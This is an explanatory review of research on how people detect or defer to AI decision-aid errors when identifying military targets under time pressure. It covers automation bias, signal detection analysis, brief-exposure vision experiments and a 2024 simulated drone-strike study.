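# Human responses to AI errors under time pressure in identifying military targets

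## Background: the operator, the machine's advice and three kinds of time limit

Identifying a military target means deciding, usually from an image, whether a person, a vehicle or a building is something that a force may lawfully attack. People did this by eye from the time aircraft first carried cameras, but software now does part of the work. It scans drone video and satellite pictures, marks the shapes that match what it was trained to find, and shows the marked image to a person. Such software is a *decision aid*, a system that gives a person a label, a warning or a recommendation and leaves the decision to them. The label is sometimes wrong, and the person often has little time to discover the error. Psychologists and political scientists have run experiments on how people respond in this situation, and journalists and investigators have collected some evidence from wars.

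The best-known decision aid of this kind is the US military's Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. The Pentagon launched that project in 2017 to help analysts who could not keep up with drone footage from conflict zones (Newsmax, *AI at War*, 2026). *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that the system had 20,000 active users by 2025, and licences at all US combatant commands (the top-level headquarters that run American operations) by early 2026.

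### From image to strike

Suppose an MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, films a vehicle on a road. Two people operate the aircraft from a ground station. The pilot flies it and commands the mission, and an enlisted sensor operator runs the cameras and guides the weapons, according to the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper* fact sheet. The sensor operator's job already includes telling valid from invalid targets on radar, infrared and low-light video, according to the copy of the job description in MOS Roadmap's *1U071*. A mission intelligence coordinator tells the crew about terrain, weather and threats. A group of imagery analysts watches the same live feed from another location. Creech Air Force Base's *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial CAP capabilities* claims that these analysts can tell a woman holding a child from a man holding a gun. The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a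 drone patrol of a single area* (2015) reports that the crew also talks constantly to commanders and lawyers, and that some of the analysts may be private contractors.

Intelligence analysts use the decision aid when they review images. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes this process in the version of the Maven Smart System that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed. The system draws in sensor data from satellites and other sources. Computer-vision algorithms (programs that classify what is in a picture) highlight images for an analyst to review. A decision-maker then chooses targets, a firing unit shoots, and analysts examine the damage. The software also carries each request for approval up the chain of command.

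For targets that turn up during an operation, the U.S. Department of Defense (2018) names the steps find, fix, track, target and engage. Italy, in a reservation that NATO (2016) printed with its targeting doctrine, places positive identification in the early "fix" step. A commander who approves a strike near the end of the sequence will therefore often work from an identification that somebody else made. The phrase "human in the loop" then covers at least two people who rely on the machine's label, an analyst who judges what the object is and a commander who judges whether to attack it. If the analyst accepts a wrong label, the commander receives it as the analyst's own finding.

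*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a case from October 2019 in which a software detection led to an attack. American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha, and most of the surveillance was directed at the compound. Maven's software detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who told the American broadcaster NPR that he and his friends, labourers at an olive press, were driving home from work. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. On this account, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but someone still had to judge whether it carried fighters, at night and in the middle of a raid.

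### Exposure duration, response deadline and tempo

Time can be short in at least three ways, and an experiment on one provides little evidence about the others. Public discussion of machine-assisted targeting tends to treat them as one. For example, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports a September 2026 congressional hearing where witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough, because AI shortens the time available to intervene.

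*Exposure duration* is how long an image stays visible. Maven's first users searched drone video for objects that might appear for only a moment. *Response deadline* is how long a person has to answer, whether or not the image is still visible. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), for example, set limits of 10 or 7 seconds for classifying an aircraft. *Tempo* is how many decisions a person must make in a given period. Official language also mixes these limits up. The 111th Attack Wing, which flies the Reaper, advertises the drone's use against "fleeting, and time sensitive targets", though a target can easily be only one of the two.

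An analyst's time can be limited by exposure, deadline or tempo. Exposure is the limit if the camera catches a pickup truck for half a second as it crosses the gap between two walls, and then the feed drops. Even if she has an hour to report on it and nothing else to do that morning, most of the hour is useless because thinking can't restore detail she never saw. The deadline is the limit if she has a clear, steady picture of a pickup that will reach a checkpoint in ten seconds. Tempo is the limit if she has to clear four hundred sharp photographs of parked pickups before her shift ends. No single photograph is urgent, but every extra minute she spends on one leaves less time for the rest.

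Each limit also gets in the way of checking a machine's label differently. After the half-second glimpse the label is still on the screen and the evidence against it has gone. With ten seconds to answer, the evidence is there, and she may not get round to comparing it with the label. With four hundred photographs she can check any label she likes, just not all of them, so she has to guess which ones deserve it. (Recorded video blurs the picture somewhat: an analyst who can pause and replay turns a short exposure into a long one, and pays for it in time.)

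Many strikes have no tight deadline. In the U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting*, "dynamic" targeting covers targets that planners identified too late, or did not select in time, for the ordinary deliberate process. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, deliberate planning of American air sorties takes 72 hours. Either process can run at a high tempo.

Published figures for the tempo of targeting measure different things. After three weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, American strikes settled at between 300 and 500 targets a day, according to a figure from the Center for Strategic and International Studies that Newsmax repeated. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson said that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the Pentagon added large language models to it, and 5,000 afterwards.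 Probasco reports that the army aims to reach a thousand decisions in one hour, counting both the targets chosen and the targets dismissed. None of these figures shows how much time each person has for a decision, because none comes with the number of people who share the work. A thousand decisions an hour would leave a single person 3.6 seconds for each. If the roughly twenty people in the 18th Airborne Corps's targeting cell divided them evenly, with one person per decision, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

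Manson's best evidence about an individual operator is an anecdote about an army artillery targeter who was sceptical at first. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets came up, with little insight into why the machine had flagged them.

### Following and rejecting advice

The clicking alone does not show whether that targeter was careless or was making sensible use of a very accurate machine. *Over-trust* means relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants, so diagnosing it requires knowing how accurate the machine is.

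*Automation bias* is the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own checking. It can lead to two kinds of error, which Kahn and colleagues define in the same way as *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a study of pathologists. In an *error of commission*, the person acts on wrong advice. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* (Enemark, 2025) gives a probable example, in which operators of the Patriot air defence system failed to override it when it falsely identified friendly aircraft as enemy targets. In an *error of omission*, the person misses something because the machine gave no alert. For example, an analyst might look only inside the boxes the software draws and overlook an ambulance outside them.

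*Algorithm aversion* is the opposite failing, in which people reject machine advice that is better than their own judgement. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. On their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead. Together, the Patriot and Vincennes cases suggest that a general instruction to trust machines less would probably not help much.

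Advice can be right or wrong, and a person can follow it or reject it, which gives four outcomes. Kahn and colleagues coded their trials this way:

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
| **Advice is wrong** | Automation bias (commission) | Correct rejection: the person catches the error |

Errors of omission have no cell, because there was no advice to follow. One trial is also not enough to justify the labels. Someone who rejects a correct recommendation may distrust machines or may feel sure of their first answer, and Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure cannot distinguish the two. Someone may also have good reason to follow a recommendation that turns out to be wrong. If a machine is right 95 times in 100 and an unaided person 70 times, a person who cannot check the machine's advice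 does best to follow it every time, and will still be wrong in five cases.

Experimenters usually ask for an answer before the advice and again after it so they can see whether people follow or reject the advice, as in the simulated drone-strike experiments of 2024. A *disagreement trial* is one in which the machine's advice contradicts the person's first answer. The *reversal rate* is the share of disagreement trials in which the person changes that answer to match the machine's. When only two answers are possible, such as "enemy" and "civilian", a person who disagrees with a wrong machine must have been right at first, so a reversal replaces a correct answer with an error. Rosbach and colleagues measure automation bias by this kind of reversal, in which an expert abandons a correct independent assessment for faulty advice. The measure leaves out trials in which the person and the machine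 make the same mistake, where no disagreement prompts a second look and the error goes uncorrected.

### Sensitivity and response bias

The four outcomes still mix sensitivity with response bias. *Response bias* is a leaning towards one answer, whatever the evidence. *Sensitivity* is how well a person tells targets from non-targets, apart from that leaning. Someone who answers "enemy" to every image will never miss an enemy and will reject every wrong "civilian" label, even if they cannot tell a tank from a tractor. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, separates sensitivity from bias using counts of *hits* (answering "enemy" to an enemy) and *false alarms* (answering "enemy" to a civilian).

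In a hypothetical example, an analyst classifies 100 enemy vehicles and 100 civilian ones without help. She then classifies a comparable set while a faulty decision aid labels every vehicle "enemy".

| | Hits (of 100 enemy vehicles) | False alarms (of 100 civilian vehicles) |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 84 | 31 |
| "Enemy" label on every image | 93 | 50 |

The theory supposes that each image gives her some amount of evidence for "enemy". For civilian vehicles those amounts scatter in a bell curve, and for enemy vehicles they scatter in a second curve of the same width, further up the scale. She answers "enemy" whenever the evidence passes a cut-off. Sensitivity, written $d'$ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, $c$, is the position of her cut-off relative to the midpoint between them. Zero means no leaning,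 and a negative value means a leaning towards "enemy". With $H$ for the hit rate and $F$ for the false-alarm rate,

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

where $z(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share $p$ of the curve below it. Without advice, $z(0.84) = 0.994$ and $z(0.31) = -0.496$, so $d' = 1.49$ and $c = -0.25$. With the labels, $z(0.93) = 1.476$ and $z(0.50) = 0$, so $d' = 1.48$ and $c = -0.74$.

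The labels shifted the operator's criterion, her cut-off for calling a vehicle an enemy, but did not change her ability to tell enemy vehicles from civilian ones. She finds nine more enemy vehicles but also calls nineteen more civilian vehicles enemies, and an evaluation that counted only hits would record an improvement. A shorter exposure would more plausibly reduce her sensitivity, $d'$. For instance, 69 hits and 31 false alarms give a $d'$ of 0.99 and a criterion of zero. A longer look could restore her sensitivity, but it would not obviously correct a shifted criterion.

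A bias towards answering "enemy" can lower the total number of errors, as it does on a road that only enemy vehicles use. But hits and false alarms have different consequences, and a false alarm in a strike decision can mean dead civilians.

American commanders say that a person always makes the final decision. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said so in March 2026, in a statement that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote. Whatever the formal rules on human judgement require, a human decision protects people from a machine's mistakes only to the extent that the person deciding notices them. According to Enemark, meaningful control may require time to check whether the AI tagged a target correctly. The question is therefore how often people catch the machine's errors when time is short, and what changes that rate. It is not settled even whether time pressure makes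 people rely on automation more or less, and Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier work with both results.

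## What people can identify from a brief image

A person can catch a machine's mistake only after seeing enough of the image to judge it themselves. How long they need depends on the task. Under good conditions, people can tell that a picture contains a car after seeing it for a few hundredths of a second. They need longer to tell which kind of car it is, and longer still to remember the picture after seeing several others.

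The visual system keeps processing a picture for perhaps 200 to 300 milliseconds (ms, thousandths of a second) after it disappears, so people easily see a picture shown for 20 ms if a blank screen follows it. A second picture in the same place cuts that processing short, an effect psychologists call *masking*. Attention and short-term memory also limit what people can identify, because someone still busy with one picture may miss the next, and most pictures fade from memory unless the viewer has an undisturbed moment after seeing them.

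### Pictures in rapid series

In *rapid serial visual presentation* (RSVP), pictures appear one after another in the same spot without a gap, so each picture masks the one before. In the 1970s, Mary Potter, a psychologist at MIT, showed that people could pick out a scene they knew only by a title, such as "a boat", when each picture lasted about an eighth of a second. *Detecting meaning in RSVP at 13 ms per picture* (Potter, Wyble and colleagues, 2013) tested durations as short as 13 ms, a single refresh of the monitor.

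The first experiment had 32 paid volunteers. In each trial, they saw six new colour photographs for 13, 27, 53 or 80 ms each. Half the volunteers read the target's name ("swan", "traffic jam") just before the series, and the other half read it only afterwards. Everyone then said whether the target had appeared. Both groups did better than chance at every duration. Knowing the name in advance helped a good deal at 80 ms but not at all at 13 ms.

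At 13 ms, people who knew the name in advance did only modestly better than chance. The published test statistics imply a sensitivity ($d'$) of about 0.7. Someone with that sensitivity and no bias towards either answer would be right about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. When Potter and colleagues lengthened the series to twelve pictures, $d'$ at 13 ms was about 0.5, or about 60% correct on the same assumption.

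The finding that people could identify pictures shown for 13 ms better than chance was controversial. According to many theories of vision, people become aware of a picture only after signals have travelled up to higher brain areas and back down, which takes at least 50 ms by one estimate. Critics also argued that photographs are poor masks (images shown straight after a picture to interrupt its processing), because a patch of plain sky in a photograph lets the same part of the previous picture linger. Later experiments repeated the design with sixteen psychology students for each kind of mask. With photographs as masks, the students again beat chance at 13 ms. With dense coloured lines, they did no better than chance at 13 or 27 ms but beat it at 53 and 80 ms.

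The dispute matters more to theories of vision than to surveillance, because nobody would want to rely on a 13 ms glimpse. At 53 and 80 ms, photograph masks interfered with recognition more than line masks did, probably because a second meaningful scene competes for the viewer's understanding. Random visual noise interfered least. If this carries over to video surveillance, cutting a feed to another stretch of road would disrupt recognition of the previous scene more than cutting it to static.

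People also need more time to answer harder questions about an image. *The Briefest of Glances* reports that people needed exposures of 19 to 67 ms, depending on the task, to classify new scenes with 75% accuracy, and reached their best performance at about 100 ms. In *Visual Recognition*, Grill-Spector and Kanwisher (2003) showed people photographs for 17 to 167 ms, followed by a mask. People named the basic category (car, bird, boat) as accurately as they could tell that the picture contained an object. They were less accurate at 33, 50 and 68 ms when they had to distinguish one kind from others in its category, such as a pigeon from other birds. Even without a mask, this finer judgement took roughly 100 ms longer. *Seeing what things are*, Jarrett's (2005) summary of the published paper, gives the delay as about 65 ms.

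Military identification mostly requires fine distinctions, such as whether a pickup has a gun mounted on the back. Analysts rarely have to work out whether something is a vehicle.

The viewers in these experiments were ordinary volunteers, many of them students, who looked at ordinary photographs. Overhead video is likely to be harder. Someone searching a cluttered scene also has to find the object, and *The (sometimes slow and sometimes fast) time course of information acquisition* describes a set of experiments in which people had no idea where the target was for the first 300 ms. The targets shared their colour with some of the other items and their shape with others, as a white pickup might in a car park. The type of picture also matters. In another RSVP experiment, recognition of memorable pictures, such as those of people and interiors, improved steadily between 13 and 80 ms. Recognition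 of less memorable pictures, which included more outdoor scenes, did not improve over that range.

### Sorting aerial and satellite images

Speed is the main limit for analysts who search satellite pictures. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded systems that use rapid glances to choose which parts of a picture analysts should examine closely.

*The Analytic Bilinear Discrimination of Single-Trial EEG Signals in Rapid Image Triage* describes software that cuts a large aerial image into small tiles and flashes them at the analyst one after another. The usual rate is 2 to 10 images a second. Electrodes on the analyst's scalp record the brain's electrical activity as an electroencephalogram (EEG). A rare target tends to evoke a distinctive wave, the P300, about 300 ms after the target appears. A program looks for that wave and ranks the tiles. According to *The effect of target and non-target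 similarity on neural classification performance*, the analyst then re-examines the tiles most likely to contain a target.

An early test showed people about 10 images a second and combined their brain signals with button presses. This method found targets in roughly a sixth of the time conventional search took, with high accuracy. AFCEA, an American association for military communications and intelligence, reports that DARPA later installed three competing prototypes at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US government. Image analysts there tried both the prototypes and the traditional method.

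Little of the evidence on brief exposure comes from trained people viewing real imagery, and the samples described here are small. The first phase of one project tested three volunteer government image analysts and fifteen pilot subjects, some of whom were commercial map analysts. *Multimodal Neural Network for Rapid Serial Visual Presentation Brain Computer Interface* had two participants, both students with training in aerial imagery. They looked through 9,411 satellite tiles, each covering 200 by 200 metres, and about a tenth of the tiles held a target. DARPA also funded work on ground-level threats, in which people watched half-second clips for a person or a vehicle. *Spectral Transfer Learning Using Information Geometry for a User-Independent Brain-Computer Interface* reports that this work used one target clip for every nine without a target.

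In these systems, analysts use the brief glance to filter tiles for a closer look. If they wrongly pick out a tile with a barn in it, they see the barn properly a few minutes later and discard it. A high sorting score is therefore weak evidence of how well anyone could decide on a strike after seeing an image for a tenth of a second. Missed tiles are the more lasting errors, because they may never get a second look. Some misses may be acceptable, since people who scan a whole image miss things as well. *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream* describes an earlier comparison with equal total search time, in which people found targets more accurately when the display came in rapid segments than when they saw all of it at once. However, the displays were letters, and the target was any vowel.

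### Missed pictures and forgotten labels

A person who answers wrongly after a rapid series of pictures may never have taken the target in, or may have taken it in and then lost it. To tell these apart, Potter and colleagues followed each trial that had a target with two photographs that both fitted the target's name, such as two different swans, and asked which one had been in the series. People who had detected the target chose correctly 73% of the time. People who had missed it scored 52%, close to chance, so they had kept nothing usable from the picture. When people had to hold twelve pictures in mind, they lost the visual detail at the two shortest durations even if they had correctly reported the target. They knew, for example, that they had seen a swan but could not say which one.

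Limits on attention also cause people to miss targets. For roughly half a second after noticing one target in a rapid series, people often miss another, a lapse called the *attentional blink*. In an experiment described in *Caffeine and attentional control*, people watched streams of 25 letters at 5.6 letters a second. One letter was red, and on half the trials a black X appeared later in the stream. In one condition, people reported the red letter and whether an X had appeared. In the other, they reported only whether an X had appeared. Both conditions used the same displays, so any extra misses when people did both tasks were due to attention rather than exposure duration.

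With photographs, the attentional blink seems to affect understanding as well as memory. *The N400 component reflecting semantic and repetition priming of visual scenes* measured a brain wave that responds to the meaning of a scene, and found it suppressed during the blink. An analyst who spots a truck while viewing 10 images a second would be at risk of missing the next few images, which may well show the rest of the convoy.

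Memory for pictures that people did see depends heavily on what comes next. These figures come from experiments by Potter and by Helene Intraub, who worked in her laboratory:

| Time in view | What followed | Recognition in a later test |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | A mask | About 50% |
| 120 ms | A mask | About 80% |
| About 100 ms | The next picture in a series | Near chance |
| 1 second | The next picture in a series | More than 90% |
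| About 100 ms | A blank of 400 ms | Almost as good as with the picture in view throughout |

A viewer can take in a picture in a tenth of a second but needs about half a second in total to store it in memory, and the screen can be blank after the picture disappears. Potter (2012), in *Recognition and Memory for Briefly Presented Scenes*, adds that viewers remember mostly the picture's meaning and only some of its visual detail.

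When pictures are labelled, the viewer has to remember the labels as well as the images. Suppose software marks each picture in a series "enemy" or "civilian", and one picture later reappears without its mark. A person may recognise the picture but not remember its label, or may remember that there were two enemies but attach one of those labels to the wrong picture. A sharper image would not prevent either mistake. An experimenter can distinguish these memory errors from a failure of sight by asking separately whether the person saw the picture before and what its label was. This distinction matters for the simulated drone-strike experiments of 2024, which showed each picture for 650 ms and then tested people's memory of the labels.

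### Mistaking a tool for a gun

The best-known experiments on misidentified weapons add a response deadline to a brief exposure. In a task that the psychologist Keith Payne published in 2001, a Black or a White face appears, then a handgun or a tool, and the viewer says which object it was. In the version used in *Cardiac afferent activity modulates the expression of racial stereotypes*, the face lasted 200 ms and the object 150 ms before a mask replaced it. According to *Anger, race, and the neurocognition of threat*, Payne found that people identified guns faster, and tools more slowly, after a Black face than after a White one. Payne also found that, under pressure to answer quickly, people mistook tools for guns more often after a Black face.

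Payne separated control from association. Let $C$ be the chance that the viewer's answer follows what they actually saw. When that control fails, let $A$ be the chance that they say "gun" anyway. Then

$$P(\text{"gun"} \mid \text{gun}) = C + A(1-C), \qquad P(\text{"gun"} \mid \text{tool}) = A(1-C).$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives $C$, which can then be used to calculate $A$. Payne attributed the effect of the faces to $A$, an automatic association between Black men and handguns.

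Invented numbers can show why hurry matters. Let $A$ be 0.6 after a Black face and 0.5 after a White one, and let an unhurried viewer have a $C$ of 0.95. That viewer calls 3% of tools guns after a Black face and 2.5% after a White one, a gap that few experiments could detect. If a deadline cuts $C$ to 0.5 and leaves $A$ unchanged, the figures become 30% and 25%. The association is no stronger than before, but it decides more of the viewer's answers because $C$ is lower. In signal detection terms, sensitivity ($d'$) falls from about 3.9 to about 1.4.

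In 2002 Joshua Correll and colleagues published a more game-like task, in which a man appears with a gun or a harmless object and the player decides whether to shoot. The results depend on the time limit. *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot* reports that when players have 850 ms, race mainly affects their speed. They are quicker to shoot an armed man if he is Black than if he is White, and slower to hold fire if an unarmed man is Black, but they make about the same number of errors for both races. Trained police officers show a similar pattern even with shorter limits.

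That pattern is hard to explain with signal detection theory, because hits and false alarms don't show how long people took to respond, and an analysis of errors alone would find no bias. In the alternative model, evidence builds up until it reaches the level at which the person responds. A deadline forces people to respond on less evidence, so any initial bias toward one answer has more effect. In *Psychological impact of mass violence depends on affective tone of media content*, sensitivity and bias in the shooting task were strongly related across participants, which is a further complication because they are separate quantities in signal detection theory.

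Later studies with police and soldiers broadly support the original finding. *Police officers' prejudice and distrust towards racialized groups* compared police officers with civilians in 2026 and found that participants were faster by about a third of a standard deviation, and made fewer mistakes by about a quarter, when an armed man was Arab than when he was White. *Understanding racial bias through electroencephalography* reports that North American military cadets fired faster and more accurately at armed figures in traditional Arab dress. The cadets were also more inclined to identify whatever a figure in that dress was holding as a gun.

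### Randomised trials and rare targets

Scores like these mean little if volunteers could have done well without looking at the images. In the first 13 ms experiment, 15 of every 20 trials contained the target, so a volunteer who always pressed "yes" would have been right 75% of the time. The target-free trials reveal this strategy, because that volunteer would get all of them wrong and have a $d'$ of zero. Potter and colleagues replaced four people who had said "yes" on more than half of the target-free trials.

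They also placed the target second, third, fourth and fifth equally often. Had it always come third, people could have ignored the other pictures. The photographs rotated across the durations from one volunteer to the next, since otherwise an easy swan at 80 ms and a hard one at 13 ms would have looked like an effect of time. The letter experiment on the attentional blink randomly varied the number of letters before the first target, from 7 to 15, which stopped people from learning when to pay attention. (Some experimenters randomise a machine's advice as well, which makes it harder to say when following the advice is a mistake.)

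Potter and colleagues always ran the durations in order from 80 ms down to 13 ms, so volunteers had some practice before they reached the shortest exposures. Another experiment randomised the order and still found recognition above chance at 13 ms with photographs as masks, so practice can't be the whole explanation.

Most of these tasks include a target in at least half the trials, whereas an analyst may watch a road for a week before anything of interest drives along it. People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*, so these tasks may understate how often analysts miss targets. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, report that misses can rise from 10% to 30 or 40%, or more, when the experimenter lowers only the share of trials with a target.

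Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition where targets appeared in 40 to 60% of trials with one where they appeared in 1 to 30%. When targets were rare, people's criterion shifted towards answering "nothing there" by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell whether a target was present, hardly changed (0.13, with a margin of error that includes zero). The true shift in criterion may be smaller, because effects were larger in smaller studies and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

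A more cautious criterion is reasonable when targets are rare. The unaided analyst in the earlier example correctly identified 84% of enemy vehicles but also mistook 31% of civilian vehicles for enemies. At those rates, if she watched 10,000 vehicles, 100 of them hostile, she would report 84 enemy vehicles and 3,069 civilian ones as hostile, and fewer than 3% of her reports would be right. Demanding more evidence would reduce the false reports, but she would also miss more of the real enemies.

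Experts are also more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of this effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners. Caruso and colleagues found no clear difference in the effect between professionals and novices, or between tasks with and without time limits. However, they suspect that tasks with strict deadlines tend to be easier in other ways, so it is still unclear whether time pressure makes the effect worse.

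Researchers also disagree about why people miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) blame lapses of concentration in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, a study of 60 members of the public. For moving displays, *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* argues that people miss them because they need more evidence before they react to an item, not because they stop searching too soon.

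The obvious remedies have mostly disappointed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts a series of seven, which included pairing two searchers and forcing people to answer more slowly. Only one helped, a burst of frequent targets with feedback in between the long stretches of rare ones, and it raised false alarms as well. (Caruso and colleagues cite other work in which a forced delay did reduce the effect.)

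Feedback can affect whether people report too few rare targets or too many. People who learn after every trial whether they were right become more reluctant to report a rare target. When people sort items into categories and never learn the answer, they can start to count doubtful examples as clear ones become rare. Searches without feedback have not reliably produced this effect. An analyst who judges whether men on a roof are fighters, and seldom finds out, is doing something closer to sorting than to searching, so she might gradually come to see more fighters than there are.

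A decision aid changes how common targets are among the images an analyst sees. If the software passes on only the images it flags, targets make up a larger share of those images than of the raw feed. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifts roughly in proportion to the difference in prevalence, so the analyst should become more willing to answer "enemy" to flagged images, even before she has looked closely at any of them. Targets are rarer among the unflagged images than in the raw feed, so she is more likely to miss the ones the software overlooked.

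## The simulated drone-strike experiments of 2024

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments in which volunteers flew a simulated armed drone with a robot as their partner. The volunteers saw a rapid series of pictures, decided whether one of them showed enemies or civilians, and then heard the robot's opinion. They did not know that this opinion was random. When the robot disagreed with them, they changed their answer in well over half of cases.

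Participants in the study could take as long as they liked to decide. News coverage of the study reached a wide audience, and some of it described their decisions as rapid.

### One trial

A slideshow first explained the task and was meant to make participants care about it. It showed a drone firing a missile, the devastation after a strike, and innocent civilians, including children. Participants learned that some destinations held violent enemies, such as members of Islamic State, and others held civilian allies. The instructions warned that any enemies they spared would go on to kill civilians, so participants could not keep civilians safe by never firing.

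In each trial the drone flew itself to a destination. The participant then saw eight greyscale aerial pictures of buildings for 650 ms each, with no gaps, so the whole series took 5.2 seconds. Four pictures had a tick on top of them, for enemies, and four had a tilde (~), for allies. One picture was the target, though the participant did not yet know which. It always came third, fourth, fifth or sixth, so two to five more pictures followed it.

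The target picture then came back without its symbol and stayed on the screen while the participant made up their mind. The rest of the trial went as follows:

1. The participant answered "enemy" or "ally" and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.
2. The robot agreed or disagreed.
3. The participant answered again, with a new confidence rating.
4. The robot commented on the second answer, for example "I still think these are allies".
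5. The participant fired a missile, which set off an animation of the site exploding, or withdrew.

The buildings' appearance did not show who was inside, so participants had to remember the symbol paired with each one and could not work it out from the final picture. With each picture shown for 650 ms, they may well have recognised most of the targets but forgotten their symbols. Participants reported only the symbol in each trial, so the results cannot distinguish this memory error from a failure to take in the picture.

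Every participant completed 12 trials and never learned whether their answers were right. Holbrook and colleagues withheld this feedback because people who make grave decisions often don't know the truth at the time.

The researchers programmed the robot to contradict the participant's first answer in half of the trials, in a fixed order, regardless of which answer was correct. Over all 12 trials, its advice was about as accurate as random guessing. The robot had told participants that it could process this kind of imagery but could make mistakes, and that the final decisions were theirs. It had also agreed with their answer in the one practice trial.

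### The two samples

The laboratory experiment had 135 participants, more than the planned 100. They were undergraduates taking part for course credit, mostly women, with an average age of 21. Roughly half sat two metres from a life-size humanoid robot that gestured, changed its facial expression and turned towards the pictures as if watching them. The other half saw the same robot projected on a screen.

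The online experiment had 423 American participants, who were 42 years old on average and were each paid $4.50. Each met one of three virtual robots. The first was the humanoid from the laboratory. The second was a box-like machine with cameras, and it spoke the same lines in the same voice. The third looked identical to the second but stopped speaking once the drone task began and gave its opinion in a text box.

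The researchers registered their predictions for both experiments in advance and published the data.

### How often people changed their answers

| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Reversal rate when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Right answers after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Strike decisions that went against the first answer, when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
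| Answers changed when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |

Each person completed six disagreement trials, so the reversal rates are based on about 800 decisions in the laboratory and 2,500 online. Participants' first answers were right more often than the 50% expected from guessing, so they had some real knowledge, and reversing their answers could make them less accurate.

The strike decisions are not independent evidence of deference, because participants had heard the robot's opinion twice before they chose whether to fire. If a participant called off an attack after agreeing that the target was hostile, the robot might say, "Wait—you're disengaging when we both agree they are enemies?"

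Participants who reversed their answer when the robot disagreed had been less confident from the start. In the laboratory, their initial confidence averaged 49, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs. Online, the averages were 50 and 67. After they reversed, their confidence stayed at about 48 in the laboratory and rose only to 54 online, so many seem to have followed the robot while still doubting that it was right.

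When the robot agreed and participants kept their answer, their confidence rose by about 16 points in both experiments, even though the robot agreed at random and its agreement was no evidence that they were right. If first answers were as accurate on these trials as on the rest, about 28% were wrong in the laboratory and 35% online, and almost nobody corrected them. An analyst who makes the same mistake as her software may also be harder to correct later, because the agreement has made her more confident.

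### Which answers people gave up

Participants were more likely to reverse a first answer of "enemy" than one of "ally". The published coefficients appear to be log-odds, the usual scale for yes-or-no outcomes. If so, the odds of a reversal were about 1.6 times as high after "enemy" as after "ally" in both experiments, and the odds that the strike decision would go against the first answer were more than twice as high.

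Holbrook and colleagues attribute the difference to a reluctance to simulate killing. They suggest that people in real situations might resist bad advice to attack more than bad advice to hold back. The instructions gave participants no strategic reason for the preference, since sparing enemies was also supposed to lead to deaths. But the slideshow had just shown them what a drone strike does to civilians. A soldier whose unit is under fire could easily have the opposite preference.

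People were also less likely to reverse an answer that was right. The published averages make it possible to estimate by how much. Let $a$ be the share of disagreement trials on which the first answer was right, $R$ the reversal rate, and $F$ the share of right answers afterwards. Let $r_c$ and $r_w$ be the reversal rates for correct and wrong first answers. A participant can end up right by keeping a correct answer or by reversing a wrong one, so

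$$R = a\,r_c + (1-a)\,r_w, \qquad F = a(1-r_c) + (1-a)\,r_w.$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first and rearranging gives

$$r_c = \frac{a + R - F}{2a}.$$

If $a$ equals the overall initial accuracy of 72.1%, laboratory participants reversed about 53% of their correct answers and 72% of their wrong ones when the robot contradicted them. This closely fits the effect in the published model. Participants had some sense of when they were right, since they reversed correct answers less often than wrong ones.

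The online averages fit less well. The same calculation gives reversal rates of 70% for correct answers and 62% for wrong ones, the opposite of the effect that the paper reports for that experiment. If correct and wrong answers had been reversed equally often, accuracy after disagreement would have been about 45%, and it should have been higher if correct answers were reversed less often. The published figure is 41.3%. The conflict would disappear if online participants had initially been right on more than 75% of disagreement trials, compared with 65% overall, but the design gives no obvious reason to expect such a gap. The accuracy figure therefore deserves some caution, though the online reversal rate is not in question.

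### Humanlike robots and perceived intelligence

The robot's body made almost no difference to whether participants followed it. In the laboratory, participants were no more likely to follow the physical robot than its projection. Online, the reversal rate was 67.9% with the humanoid, 68.9% with the talking machine and 65.1% with the machine that used a text box. The differences between the text box and the two talking robots were statistically significant but small, and speech seems to explain them better than a human shape does.

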